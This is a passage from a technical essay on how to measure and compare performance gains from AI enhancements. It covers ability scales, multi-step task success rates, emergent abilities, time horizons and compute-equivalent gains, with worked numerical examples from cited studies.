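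A single ability value is thus a decent first approximation for comparing general models, but a worse one for enhancements, which often improve one skill. A web browser makes a model better at finding facts but does little for its geometry, so the gain on a general index depends on how many of the benchmarks involve looking things up. The natural remedy is to measure the gain on a scale for the skill being improved. Epoch publishes separate values for mathematics and software engineering, although these rest on fewer benchmarks.

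The unit of ability also comes from the formula rather than from observation. As Choi explains, any increasing transformation of ability fits the answers equally well if one rewrites each item's formula to match. With A = e^θ and B = e^b, for example, the Rasch model becomes p = A / (A + B) and makes identical predictions, but equal gains in θ become larger gains in A for stronger models. Epoch's finding that progress nearly doubled in speed also depends on the scale. Changing the unit or zero point would not affect it, but a curved rescaling would.

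This objection is correct, but by Levine's result, θ is essentially the only scale on which all items have parallel curves. We need data to tell whether a given set of tasks has such a scale.

Discrimination causes a more practical difficulty. If hard items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than easy items do, strong models will pull ahead on hard items even with no extra ability on them. When Meng and colleagues estimated the discrimination of hard problems and the extra gain of newer models together, the sign of the gain depended on where the software started its search. Fitting the two-parameter model first and looking for leftover gains afterwards was worse, and gave an estimate of 0.016 in a simulation where the true extra gain was 0.50.

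They therefore set the discrimination of hard problems, relative to the others, by hand. The extra gain is 1.35 at a discrimination of 0.55, 0.74 at 0.83, 0.40 at 1.00, and zero at about 1.22. They call 1.00 the conservative choice because their own estimate is 0.83. But in one of their simulations, data with a true discrimination of 1.00 also produced an estimate of 0.83, so 1.00 may be the right value and 0.40 a middling estimate of the extra gain.

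Poorly estimated discrimination is a serious problem for claims that an enhancement helps more on hard tasks than on easy ones. It matters less for judging whether a larger model gains less than a smaller one. On the same item, both models' gains are multiplied by the same discrimination, a, so their ratio doesn't depend on it.

An enhancement may also change which items are hard. Suppose half of a benchmark's items are arithmetic problems and half are reading problems, all with difficulty 0, and a calculator lowers the difficulty of the arithmetic problems by 2. A model with ability 0 rises from 50% to 69%, and a model with ability 2 rises from 88% to 93%. An analyst who fits a single ability to all the items will find a gain of 0.80 for the weaker model and 0.61 for the stronger one. The gain seems to shrink on the ability scale, although the calculator made every arithmetic problem easier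 by the same amount for both models.

Psychologists call this differential item functioning, and they look for it by estimating item difficulties separately for each group of test-takers. Here the groups would be runs with and without the calculator. With the calculator, the arithmetic problems would be easier relative to the reading problems, and the analyst could report a gain of 2 on arithmetic and 0 on reading for both models.

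## Tasks with many steps

To fix a bug in a large project, an AI model has to find the right file, understand the code, write a change and check that nothing else broke. Evaluators usually give it credit only if every step succeeds. This all-or-nothing scoring distorts measured gains by an amount that depends on the number of steps, so the same enhancement can seem to help weak models more on short tasks and strong models more on long ones.

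### How small errors multiply

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting all n right is

success rate = pⁿ

Setting this to one half and solving for n gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

n₅₀ = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

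The approximation holds when errors are rare. Suppose an enhancement halves the chance of an error at each step, both for a weak model that initially gets 90% of steps right and for a strong one that gets 99% right.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Success per step | 90% → 95% | 99% → 99.5% |
| Success on 10-step tasks | 34.9% → 59.9% | 90.4% → 95.1% |
| Points gained | 25.0 | 4.7 |
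| Success on 100-step tasks | 0.003% → 0.6% | 36.6% → 60.6% |
| Points gained | 0.6 | 24.0 |
| Steps completed half the time | 6.6 → 13.5 | 69 → 138 |

On 10-step tasks the weak model gains about five times as many points as the strong one, but on 100-step tasks the strong model gains about forty times as many as the weak one. The strong model's gain overtakes the weak model's between 35 and 36 steps. Each model gains most, about 25 points, on tasks close to the length it can complete half the time once enhanced.

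Log-odds don't settle whether gains shrink with model size. On that scale the weak model gains more than the strong one at both lengths, 1.03 against 0.72 on the short tasks and 5.41 against 0.98 on the long ones. But its gain on the long tasks is a rise from one success in about 38,000 attempts to one in 169. On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, the enhanced weak model would fail every task 55% of the time, so there is also a floor effect.

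The task length that each model completes half the time is inversely proportional to its error rate per step, so halving that error rate doubles the length for both models. Comparing lengths as a ratio is therefore equivalent to measuring the error cut on a single step instead of the whole task. The ratio of the new length to the old can be calculated from whole-task scores as ln S₀ / ln S₁, without knowing how many steps the tasks have, but only if all the tasks are equally long and equally hard, which is never quite true. Counted in steps instead of as a ratio, the strong model's gain is still ten times as large, 69 steps against 7.

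### The dispute over sudden abilities

This formula became well known through an argument about larger models rather than enhanced ones. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Some of their cases were enhancements. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning on instructions and writing out intermediate steps helped substantially only in models with 100 billion parameters or more.

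Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, answered that the suddenness comes from the researcher's choice of metric. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short fragments of text. Its average prediction error per token, L(N), falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, and it picks the right token with probability e^(−L(N)). If an answer counts only when all n tokens are right, then

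accuracy ≈ e^(−n·L(N))

For long answers, the chance of getting every token right stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rises sharply, even though accuracy on each token improves gradually.

Berti and colleagues cite three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If the three digits of the answer are treated as independent, the cube roots of these scores give per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Per-digit accuracy rises by about 22 points over the first doubling in size and by 50 over the thirteenfold increase that follows. The jump from 8% to 80% therefore doesn't require per-digit accuracy to improve faster as models grow.

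Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they replaced accuracy with token edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct an answer, the jumps became smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that over 92% of the abilities labelled emergent there appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing. They acknowledge in a footnote that tokens are not independent, but defend assuming independence because the resulting curves match the published ones.

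Berti and colleagues are not persuaded, partly because token edit distance may be a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point to tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation, on which Wei and colleagues saw jumps even with partial credit.

Du, Zeng and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and scored intermediate versions on twelve datasets. On four of them, including the multiple-choice exam MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the training loss (the average prediction error) fell to about 2.2. They then rescored the two exams using the probability the model gave to the right answer,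 and the squared error of its probabilities, instead of accuracy. The turning point remained under both measures, though scores rose gradually after it rather than jumping.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained the same small networks hundreds of times from different random starting points. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit ones. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the share that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains one network per size may therefore see either a jump or a smooth line, depending on luck. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error.

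*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. That seems right, so if an enhancement appears to help only above a certain model size, the result means little until someone has checked the success rate per step or per token. That rate may not change smoothly with model size either.

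### An experiment with nothing but steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same formula to argue that progress can look slower than it is. If the task length that a model completes half the time doubles repeatedly from one step to 32, its accuracy per step must rise from 50% to 70.7%, 84.1%, 91.7%, 95.8% and 97.9%. Each gain in accuracy is smaller than the last, so progress appears to flatten on short tests while task length grows exponentially.

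Sinha and colleagues' experiment, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, uses a task that consists only of repeated steps and needs no outside knowledge or planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At every turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, all answering without written reasoning.

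All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. That implies an average success rate of at most about 95.5% per turn, so first-turn accuracy was a poor guide to performance over many turns. Larger models went considerably longer without an error than smaller ones, with no sign that the benefit of size was running out, though Sinha and colleagues tested too few sizes per family to fit a scaling law.

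They also measured how many words a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100. Among the strongest reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate per step is constant, GPT-5 makes one mistake in about 9,750 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet one in 1,940 and Gemini 2.5 Pro one in 540. All three would score between 99.8% and 100% on a test of single steps.

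Part of R1's advantage comes from the extra training that taught it to reason, so the roughly twentyfold gain isn't due only to writing out steps. Sinha and colleagues also tested a majority vote over many short answers from Gemma3-12B, using as many tokens as written reasoning would, and the model improved only marginally. The task is artificial, and they describe success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

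### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures the length of real tasks by the time a skilled person needs for them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it. They fit a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths:

ln(S / (1 − S)) = β · ln(h / t)

S is the model's success rate on tasks that take a person time t, β sets how steeply success falls as t increases, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

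If an enhancement raises the horizon from h to h′ and leaves β unchanged, it adds β·ln(h′/h) to the log-odds of success on tasks of every length. Doubling the horizon therefore adds about 0.69β, whether the model started at ten minutes or ten hours. Ratios of horizons express log-odds gains in more intuitive units, as long as β is the same for both models.

The time-horizon scale has no upper limit, but any set of tasks has a longest one. If a model solved them all, the fit would give no finite horizon, just as a perfect score gives no finite log-odds. METR stated in May 2026, in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models", that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A scaffold that doubled a model's horizon from one hour to two would show up clearly, but nobody could now verify a doubling from 16 hours to 32. Gains among the strongest models may therefore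 look smaller or larger than they are because there are too few long tasks.

The 50% success threshold is also a choice. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, although in their data both doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 and 207 days. Individual models can be less consistent. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Toby Ord observes that Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average one at 80%. The data are almost no help in estimating the 99% horizon. Ord compares two curves that fit about equally well, and one gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the other.

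### When steps are not independent

Real agents fail at varying rates, make mistakes that affect later steps, and sometimes repair those mistakes. The equal doubling in the first example depends on none of this happening.

A constant rate was Ord's own starting assumption in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% one, whereas Kwa and colleagues measured a quarter to a sixth. Ord dropped the assumption in 2026 after another researcher, Gus Hamilton, fitted a more flexible curve,

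S = exp(−(t / s)^k)

where s sets the time scale and k < 1 means that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. The estimates for AI agents cluster around k = 0.6. If an enhancement halves the risk at every moment, the horizon on this curve grows by a factor of 2^(1/k), which is 3.2 for k = 0.6 instead of 2. The factor is still the same for weak and strong models, provided k is. Ord notes that k has changed little as models improved.

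Reading k this way can mislead when tasks differ in their risk of failure per step. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks carry a 10% risk at every step and the other half carry 1%. From the table above, the average success rate is 62.7% at 10 steps and 18.3% at 100. An analyst who assumed identical tasks would infer a risk per step of 4.6% from the short tasks and 1.7% from the long ones. The risk is constant within every task, but the estimate falls because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the tasks with 1% risk.

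Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this ambiguity affects the horizon curve in general, and uses repeated runs of the same task to avoid it. If failures were independent slips, an agent would often pass a task once and fail it the next time. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases in METR's data, compared with about 60% expected if failures were independent. So a large part of the variation is between tasks, not between steps.

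Zhao finds no evidence that risk declines within a task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data release, it seems to rise. In the newer release, the apparent rise disappears when Zhao includes only tasks that people were timed on. By Zhao's median estimates, halving the risk would multiply the strongest models' horizons by only 1.3 to 1.4. The estimates of 1/k also fall as models' horizons grow. If that pattern is real, the same cut in risk would lengthen a strong model's horizon by a smaller factor than a weak one's, but Zhao declines to interpret the pattern because the choice of tasks might produce it. The work is a single-author preprint whose assumptions can't be verified from the data, and Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics.

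Sinha and colleagues tested dependence between steps directly by replacing the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more the model made. Very large models handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but their size did not protect them from a history full of errors. Reasoning did protect the Qwen3 models. Removing old turns from Gemma3-12B's input also helped, which works in this task because the model needs only the latest total. Enhancements like these stop one mistake from causing more, a benefit that pⁿ does not include.

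An agent's ability to recover from errors changes the comparison more. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by a newer model, and thought the newer model was much better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating them. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, the risk of a fatal error at each step is (1 − p)(1 − r).

Suppose a scaffold that makes the model check its work raises r, the share of errors the model repairs, by ten percentage points. A strong model that makes errors on 1% of steps and already repairs 80% of them would then repair 90%. This halves its fatal errors and doubles the length of task it completes half the time, from about 350 steps to 690. A weak model that makes errors on 10% of steps and goes from repairing 20% of them to 30% improves only from 8.3 steps to 9.6. Here the stronger model gains more, even when the gain is measured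 as a ratio. This may be why Reflexion, which relies on self-repair, did not help StarChat-beta.

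## Gains expressed as training compute, and the flattening curve

Points, log-odds and task lengths all measure a gain in units that depend on the test. Ten more points on a mathematics benchmark are hard to compare with ten more on a knowledge quiz, so Davidson and colleagues expressed gains as the increase in training compute that would have produced them. They estimated that most of the enhancements they surveyed raised scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have.

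### Extra compute and saved compute

Davidson and colleagues calculate the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its score p without the enhancement. The training has to be compute-optimal, which means that no smaller amount of compute would have reached p.
2. Measure the score p* of a model with the same compute C and the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to score p*, again with optimal training.
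4. Divide C′ by C.

Let f(C) be the score of an unenhanced model with compute C, and g(C) the score of an enhanced one. The four steps then amount to

extra compute needed = f⁻¹(g(C)) / C

where f⁻¹ turns a score back into the compute that produces it. Davidson and colleagues point out that an equally valid definition would ask how much compute the enhancement saves, that is, how much smaller an enhanced model could be and still match the plain one:

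compute saved = C / g⁻¹(f(C))

The two definitions agree if the gain is the same at every scale. In this invented example it isn't.

| Training compute | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without the enhancement | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Score with it | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Extra compute needed | 100-fold | between 10- and 100-fold | 10-fold | more than 1-fold |
| Compute saved | more than 1-fold | more than 10-fold | 100-fold | 10-fold |

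The model with 100 units of compute scores 60% without the enhancement and 80% with it. A plain model needs 1,000 units to reach 80%, which is 10 times as much compute. An enhanced model needs only 1 unit to reach 60%, which is 100 times less. Both numbers are correct, and a paper could report either as the CEG of this enhancement at this size.

The two measures differ because the compute saved at 100 units is the gain of the model trained with one unit. The compute saved is therefore larger than the extra compute needed when gains shrink with size, and smaller when gains grow. The extra compute needed by the largest model is unknown because nobody has trained a plain model that scores 90%, though the table gives the compute it saves. For the smallest model, the compute saved is unknown.

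Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and seldom had enough published scores to draw either curve, so they mostly looked for a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain one. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, and GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain is more than 20. Such a pair gives a lower bound without any assumptions about the curves. For each benchmark they kept the highest bound they found, unless they had a specific reason to reject it. They also note that researchers tend to publish comparisons with larger models when these make their method look better. Both the choice of the highest bound and this selective publication push the estimates up.

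### Why the score scale drops out, and how it returns

The exact entries in the table, such as the hundredfold and tenfold gains, don't depend on the scale used for the score. An enhanced model with 100 units of compute and a plain one with 1,000 both score 80%, or 1.39 in log-odds, and they would still be equal on any other scale that preserves order. Formally, replacing f and g by φ(f) and φ(g) for an increasing function φ leaves f⁻¹(g(C)) unchanged. Someone who has measured both curves can read the gain horizontally, from one curve to the other, without choosing between percentage points, error reduction and log-odds.

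CEG is useful for judging whether gains shrink with model size because rescaling the scores can't remove a difference in CEG between two models. Compute also has a natural zero and a physical unit, so a ratio of two amounts of compute has a definite meaning, which a ratio of two benchmark scores often lacks.

The choice of scale matters again when an enhanced model's score falls between or beyond the scores of the measured plain models. In the example, the enhanced model with 10 units scores 70%, which lies between the plain models with 100 and 1,000 units. A straight line in points between those two puts 70% at 316 units, a gain of 32, while a straight line in log-odds puts it at 282 units, a gain of 28. The two gains are close because the plain models' scores on either side limit the gain to between 10 and 100. But the enhanced model with 1,000 units scores 90%, above every plain model.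 Extending the line in points gives a gain of 3.2 and extending it in log-odds gives 6.7, and the data give no basis for choosing between them.

One can state this more generally. If both models lie on the plain curve f, the logarithm of the CEG is the difference between two values of log f⁻¹, one at the enhanced score and one at the plain score. But log f⁻¹ is itself an increasing function of the score, so it is one of the infinitely many scales on which gains can be compared. Assuming a shape for the curve amounts to choosing that scale:

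- If the score rises by a constant number of points per tenfold compute, the CEG ranks gains in the same order as points do.
- If the log-odds rise by a constant amount, it ranks them as log-odds do.
- If each tenfold increase removes a constant share of the errors, it ranks them as the error cut does.

The interval test therefore applies to compute as well. If a weaker model catches up with a stronger one once both have the enhancement, the weaker model has the larger CEG whatever the shape of the curve, provided it rises. If the stronger model stays ahead, as GPT-4 did on HumanEval with both Reflexion and LATS, which model has the larger CEG can depend on the curve's shape.

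### Dividing by a slope

When data are scarce, researchers usually assume a straight line in points against the logarithm of compute. Suppose the score rises by s points for every tenfold increase. An enhancement that adds d points is then worth d/s tenfold increases, so

CEG = 10^(d/s)

The gain d sits in the exponent, divided by the slope. The table shows what a 10-point gain is worth at different slopes.

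| Points per tenfold compute (s) | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEG of a 10-point gain | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | 100,000 | 10 billion |

As the curve flattens, the compute equivalent of the same 10-point gain grows without limit. Small errors in the slope s also change the CEG greatly. If s is 5 but could be anywhere from 4 to 6, the CEG of a 10-point gain could range from 46 to 316.

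Minerva is an example of this effect in real data. Google made it by fine-tuning its PaLM language models on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers, cleaned in a way that preserved the mathematical notation. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to PaLM's scores on four benchmarks and used it to convert Minerva's gains, with and without a majority vote over many answers, into equivalent increases in training compute.

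| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses (university science problems) | 67 | 2,400 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science questions) | 5 | 12 |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 5 | 6 |

Majority voting multiplies the gain by about 700 on MATH and by 1.2 on GSM8K. The largest gain, 1.2 million, can't be taken literally. Even for the smallest PaLM model, with 8 billion parameters, it would imply about 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP of training compute, more than 2,000 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues call some of these numbers implausibly high and suspect that the straight-line fit is the cause. A more reliable estimate is that fine-tuning gives a gain of at least 67 on MATH and OCWCourses, because the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on both.

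MATH and OCWCourses were the hardest of the four benchmarks. PaLM's scores on them were probably still near the floor, where extra compute adds few points, so the slope is flat there for the same reason it is flat near the top of the scale. HumanEval also has such a floor. Scores rose by about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute between Meta's LLaMA models with 7 and 65 billion parameters, and by about 31 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A 10-point gain corresponds to a sevenfold increase in compute at the first slope and a twofold increase at the second.

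Early estimates of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting were also higher than later ones. On GSM8K, it improved the 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter version did, a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 9. On a toy task, joining the last letters of words, the CEG was more than 67. Davidson and colleagues then repeated the calculation with scores Anthropic had published for its 52- and 175-billion-parameter models, and the CEG was between 1.2 and 2.0 on seven of eight datasets.

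The newer figure may show a smaller gain for two reasons. Google had trained its largest PaLM on too little text for its size, so the plain models improved less with scale than they should have, which made the enhancement look better by comparison. The newer datasets also involve less mathematics and symbol manipulation, where written reasoning helps most. If undertraining is responsible, the old figure was wrong. If the tasks are responsible, both figures are correct for the tasks they measured.

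On the eighth dataset, a set of algebra questions called Aqua, chain-of-thought prompting raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score by more than ten points. The calculation nevertheless gives a CEG of 0.05, which would mean that prompting made the model as bad as one trained with a twentieth of the compute. Without the prompt, the larger model had scored worse than the smaller one, so the slope was negative, and dividing a positive gain by a negative slope gives a loss. A slope of exactly zero would have made the CEG infinite, as Lifland and colleagues warn for benchmarks on which larger models do worse.

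Davidson and colleagues gave no compute-equivalent gain (CEG) for many scaffolds because no plain model can do the tasks at all. They suggested comparing two scaffolds with each other instead.

### The HumanEval gains under four curves

HumanEval is a better case, because plain models can attempt it and the published scores cover a wide range. Lifland and colleagues listed eleven models, from GPT-Neo-2.7B (6 × 10²¹ FLOP, 6.4%) to GPT-4 (an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, average score 79%). They fitted a logistic curve on which log-odds rise by 1.164 for every tenfold increase in compute. The table converts the gains from Reflexion and LATS into training compute using this curve and three others that pass exactly through the plain scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The conversion uses the common estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5.

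| Assumed curve | Reflexion, GPT-3.5 | Reflexion, GPT-4 | LATS, GPT-3.5 | LATS, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in points (30.9 per tenfold) | 4.4 | 2.4 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Logistic, fitted to eleven models | 5.2 | 7.1 | 49 | 19 |
| Logistic, through the two models | 3.9 | 5.1 | 25 | 12 |
| Constant error cut per tenfold, through the two models | 3.5 | 8.6 | 33 | 29 |

On the straight line, the gain from Reflexion was equivalent to almost twice as much training compute for GPT-3.5 as for GPT-4. On the other three curves, it was equivalent to more compute for GPT-4. The curve's shape alone causes this reversal, since three of the curves agree exactly on both plain models. The gain from LATS was smaller for GPT-4 on all four curves, but the ratio of GPT-3.5's gain to GPT-4's ranged from almost 6 on the straight line to 1.1 on the last curve.

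The straight line reaches 100% at about 4.8 times GPT-4's compute, so even an enhancement that solved every problem could not have a larger CEG for GPT-4. For GPT-3.5 the limit is 48 times. The compute figures therefore have the same ceiling effect as the gains in points. On the fitted logistic curve, the CEG has no such limit and is close to the square of the odds ratio, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses as log-odds, including noise near 100%. With the slope held fixed, Reflexion's gain for GPT-4 is 1.4 times its gain for GPT-3.5, but sampling error of one standard error in either direction gives a range of 0.6 to 3 for that ratio.

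The CEG estimate is also better supported for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 with Reflexion scored 68.1%, between the plain scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Any rising curve through those two plain scores therefore gives a CEG between 1 and 10, and the three such curves in the table give values between 3.5 and 4.4. GPT-4 with Reflexion scored 91.0%, higher than any plain model on the list, so its CEG depends entirely on how the curve is extrapolated beyond the measured scores.

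More data of the same kind won't necessarily settle how the curve continues. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both a straight line and a saturating curve to benchmark scores against the compute spent on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Both matched the observations well over the fitted range but gave different predictions beyond it. Which one predicted later scores better varied across training runs and benchmarks.

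Measuring the compute saved avoids some of this. It requires fitting a curve through the enhanced scores, 68.1% for GPT-3.5 and 91.0% for GPT-4, and finding where an enhanced model would match plain GPT-4's 79%, which lies between the two measured scores. The compute saved is a factor of 3.3 on a straight line, 4.3 on a logistic curve and 4.7 if errors fall by a constant share with each doubling of compute. These figures describe the gain of a model with roughly a quarter of GPT-4's compute. GPT-3.5's gains on the same curves are 4.4, 3.9 and 3.5, so the gain still shrinks with size on the straight line and grows on the other two, but all six numbers fall between 3.3 and 4.7. Within the range of the data, Reflexion was equivalent to about a fourfold increase in compute, and any trend with size was small.

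GPT-4's baseline score and the compute estimates add further uncertainty. The baseline affects both the gain and the slope. If GPT-4 alone scores 67%, the straight line makes Reflexion worth an 11-fold increase in training compute for GPT-3.5 and a 19-fold increase for GPT-4. If it scores 87%, the increases are 3.3-fold and 1.3-fold. The compute estimates change the size of the gains but not their order. If GPT-4 took 100 times as much compute as GPT-3.5 instead of 10, every gain on the three curves through the two models would be squared, so the larger gain would stay larger.

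Applying the four-step definition to a fitted curve overstates the CEG when a model already scores above the curve without the enhancement. The logistic curve of Lifland and colleagues, with compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP (the unit that reproduces their fit), predicts 41% for GPT-3.5 and 69% for GPT-4, below the actual 48.1% and 79%. Dividing the compute the curve assigns to the enhanced score by the model's actual compute then gives Reflexion a CEG of 9 for GPT-3.5 and 19 for GPT-4, but part of each figure comes from the model's plain score already being above the curve. Measuring both the plain and the enhanced score along the curve, as in the table, removes that part.

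There is much less data for HotPotQA, which has multi-step questions. Its slope can only be estimated from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose scores differ by about 15 points. LATS added 39 points, so Davidson and colleagues put its CEG at about 400, but called the estimate very uncertain. If the slope were 20 points instead of 15, the CEG would be about 90.

### A flat benchmark or diminishing returns to compute

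A high CEG may mean that the enhancement is good, or only that extra training compute raises scores little on that stretch of the curve. The curve may be flat there because scores are near the test's maximum, or because larger models really are improving less. The difference matters for forecasts, since a new benchmark would fix the first problem but not the second.

Compute is a sensible common unit only if adding more of it improves models in a regular way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a tenfold increase in compute has tended to bring predictable improvements across diverse tasks and over six orders of magnitude of model size. The report adds that these regularities are empirical, may break down at larger scales, and concern technical measures rather than usefulness.

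Benchmark scores follow a flatter path at both ends. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores on six benchmarks for more than 7,000 fine-tuned versions of openly available models. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed. A saturating S-curve described this boundary about as well as a much more flexible curve did:

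score = y₀ + L·σ(a + βz), where z = log₁₀(compute)

Here σ is the logistic function, y₀ is the floor and y₀ + L the ceiling, which can be below 100%. The slope per tenfold compute is Lβσ(1 − σ), and it goes to zero at both the floor and the ceiling. Solving the formula for compute gives

log₁₀(CEG) = (1/β) × the gain in corrected log-odds

with the log-odds corrected for the floor and the ceiling as before. The old difficulty of knowing the ceiling is now in the exponent. Suppose β is 1.5, the floor is zero, and an enhancement takes a model from 70% to 80%. With a ceiling of 100% the CEG is 2.3, with 85% it is 6.6, and with 82% it is 19. If the ceiling is 80% or less, no amount of compute matches the enhancement.

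Zhang and colleagues found that the boundary was stable over time on four of the six benchmarks, so a curve fitted to one generation of models predicted the next one well. On the hardest MATH problems, the boundary kept rising. The best 13-billion-parameter models went from about 3% to about 94% on those problems between the earliest and the latest releases. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, they rose only from 15% to 52%. A CEG on MATH therefore goes out of date as soon as developers find better training methods, because they would no longer train the plain models used for comparison.

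These results also show that a test can look saturated while size still matters. Small models already score 94% on the MATH problems, so larger ones have almost no points left to gain. Compute therefore appears to have stopped helping with mathematics if we look only at points. In log-odds, however, the late advantage of size is greater on MATH (a coefficient of 0.76) than on MMLU-Pro (0.47), where larger models are still clearly ahead in points.

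Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, drew the opposite kind of conclusion from MMLU-Pro. The paper fitted an S-curve anchored to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and interpreted its flattening top as a wall for language models. But every S-curve flattens, and a score that can't exceed 100% must eventually flatten even if the models keep improving. Two anchor points are also weak evidence of where that happens.

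Training loss is a better place to look for real diminishing returns, because it isn't a mark out of 100. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, used a formula fitted to earlier experiments:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The loss cannot fall below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. Increasing training compute from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP lowers the loss by 0.061, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.043. Returns to compute therefore diminish on this scale, even though no benchmark is involved. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that a developer on a fixed budget of $1,000 would eventually come close to one whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year, because better chips and algorithms help both, and the richer developer's extra compute improves its models less and less.

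They then tried the same argument on MMLU. Their fitted curve levels off at 80% because no model in their data scored higher, and they note that convergence on such a test may reflect the limits of the task rather than of the models.

A year later, some of the same researchers showed how much the conclusion depends on the unit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on any measure with an upper bound, the gap between a rich and a poor developer must close in the long run. Every percentage score has such a bound, so a closing gap on a benchmark scored this way is no evidence that compute has lost its value. On measures without an upper bound, the gap can keep growing. It does so on log(1/ε), where ε is a model's error rate, because this measure, roughly the number of nines in the model's reliability, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.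 The paper gives the example of two software engineers, one who checks an agent's work every few hours and cares about its success rate, which can't pass 100%, and another who cares how long a task the agent can finish, which has no limit.

Under the formula for loss, each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining loss above the floor. Here also, returns diminish in units of loss but are constant as a share of that remaining loss.

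Fogelson and colleagues connect loss to error rates by treating a task as a chain of T tokens that must all be right. When the error rate is small, it is about T times the loss above the floor, so halving the errors means halving that loss, which takes about 90 times as much compute. If that were true of HumanEval, Reflexion's effect on GPT-4, whose errors it divided by 2.3, would be equivalent to roughly 240 times the compute. The HumanEval scores suggest a far smaller figure, because GPT-4 made 2.5 times fewer errors than GPT-3.5 with an estimated ten times the compute. At that rate, halving the errors takes only about six times the compute. Perhaps GPT-4 owes much of its lead to better data and fine-tuning, or the tokens of a program are too interdependent for the formula. Either explanation would make it unsafe to use the theoretical slope in place of a measured one.

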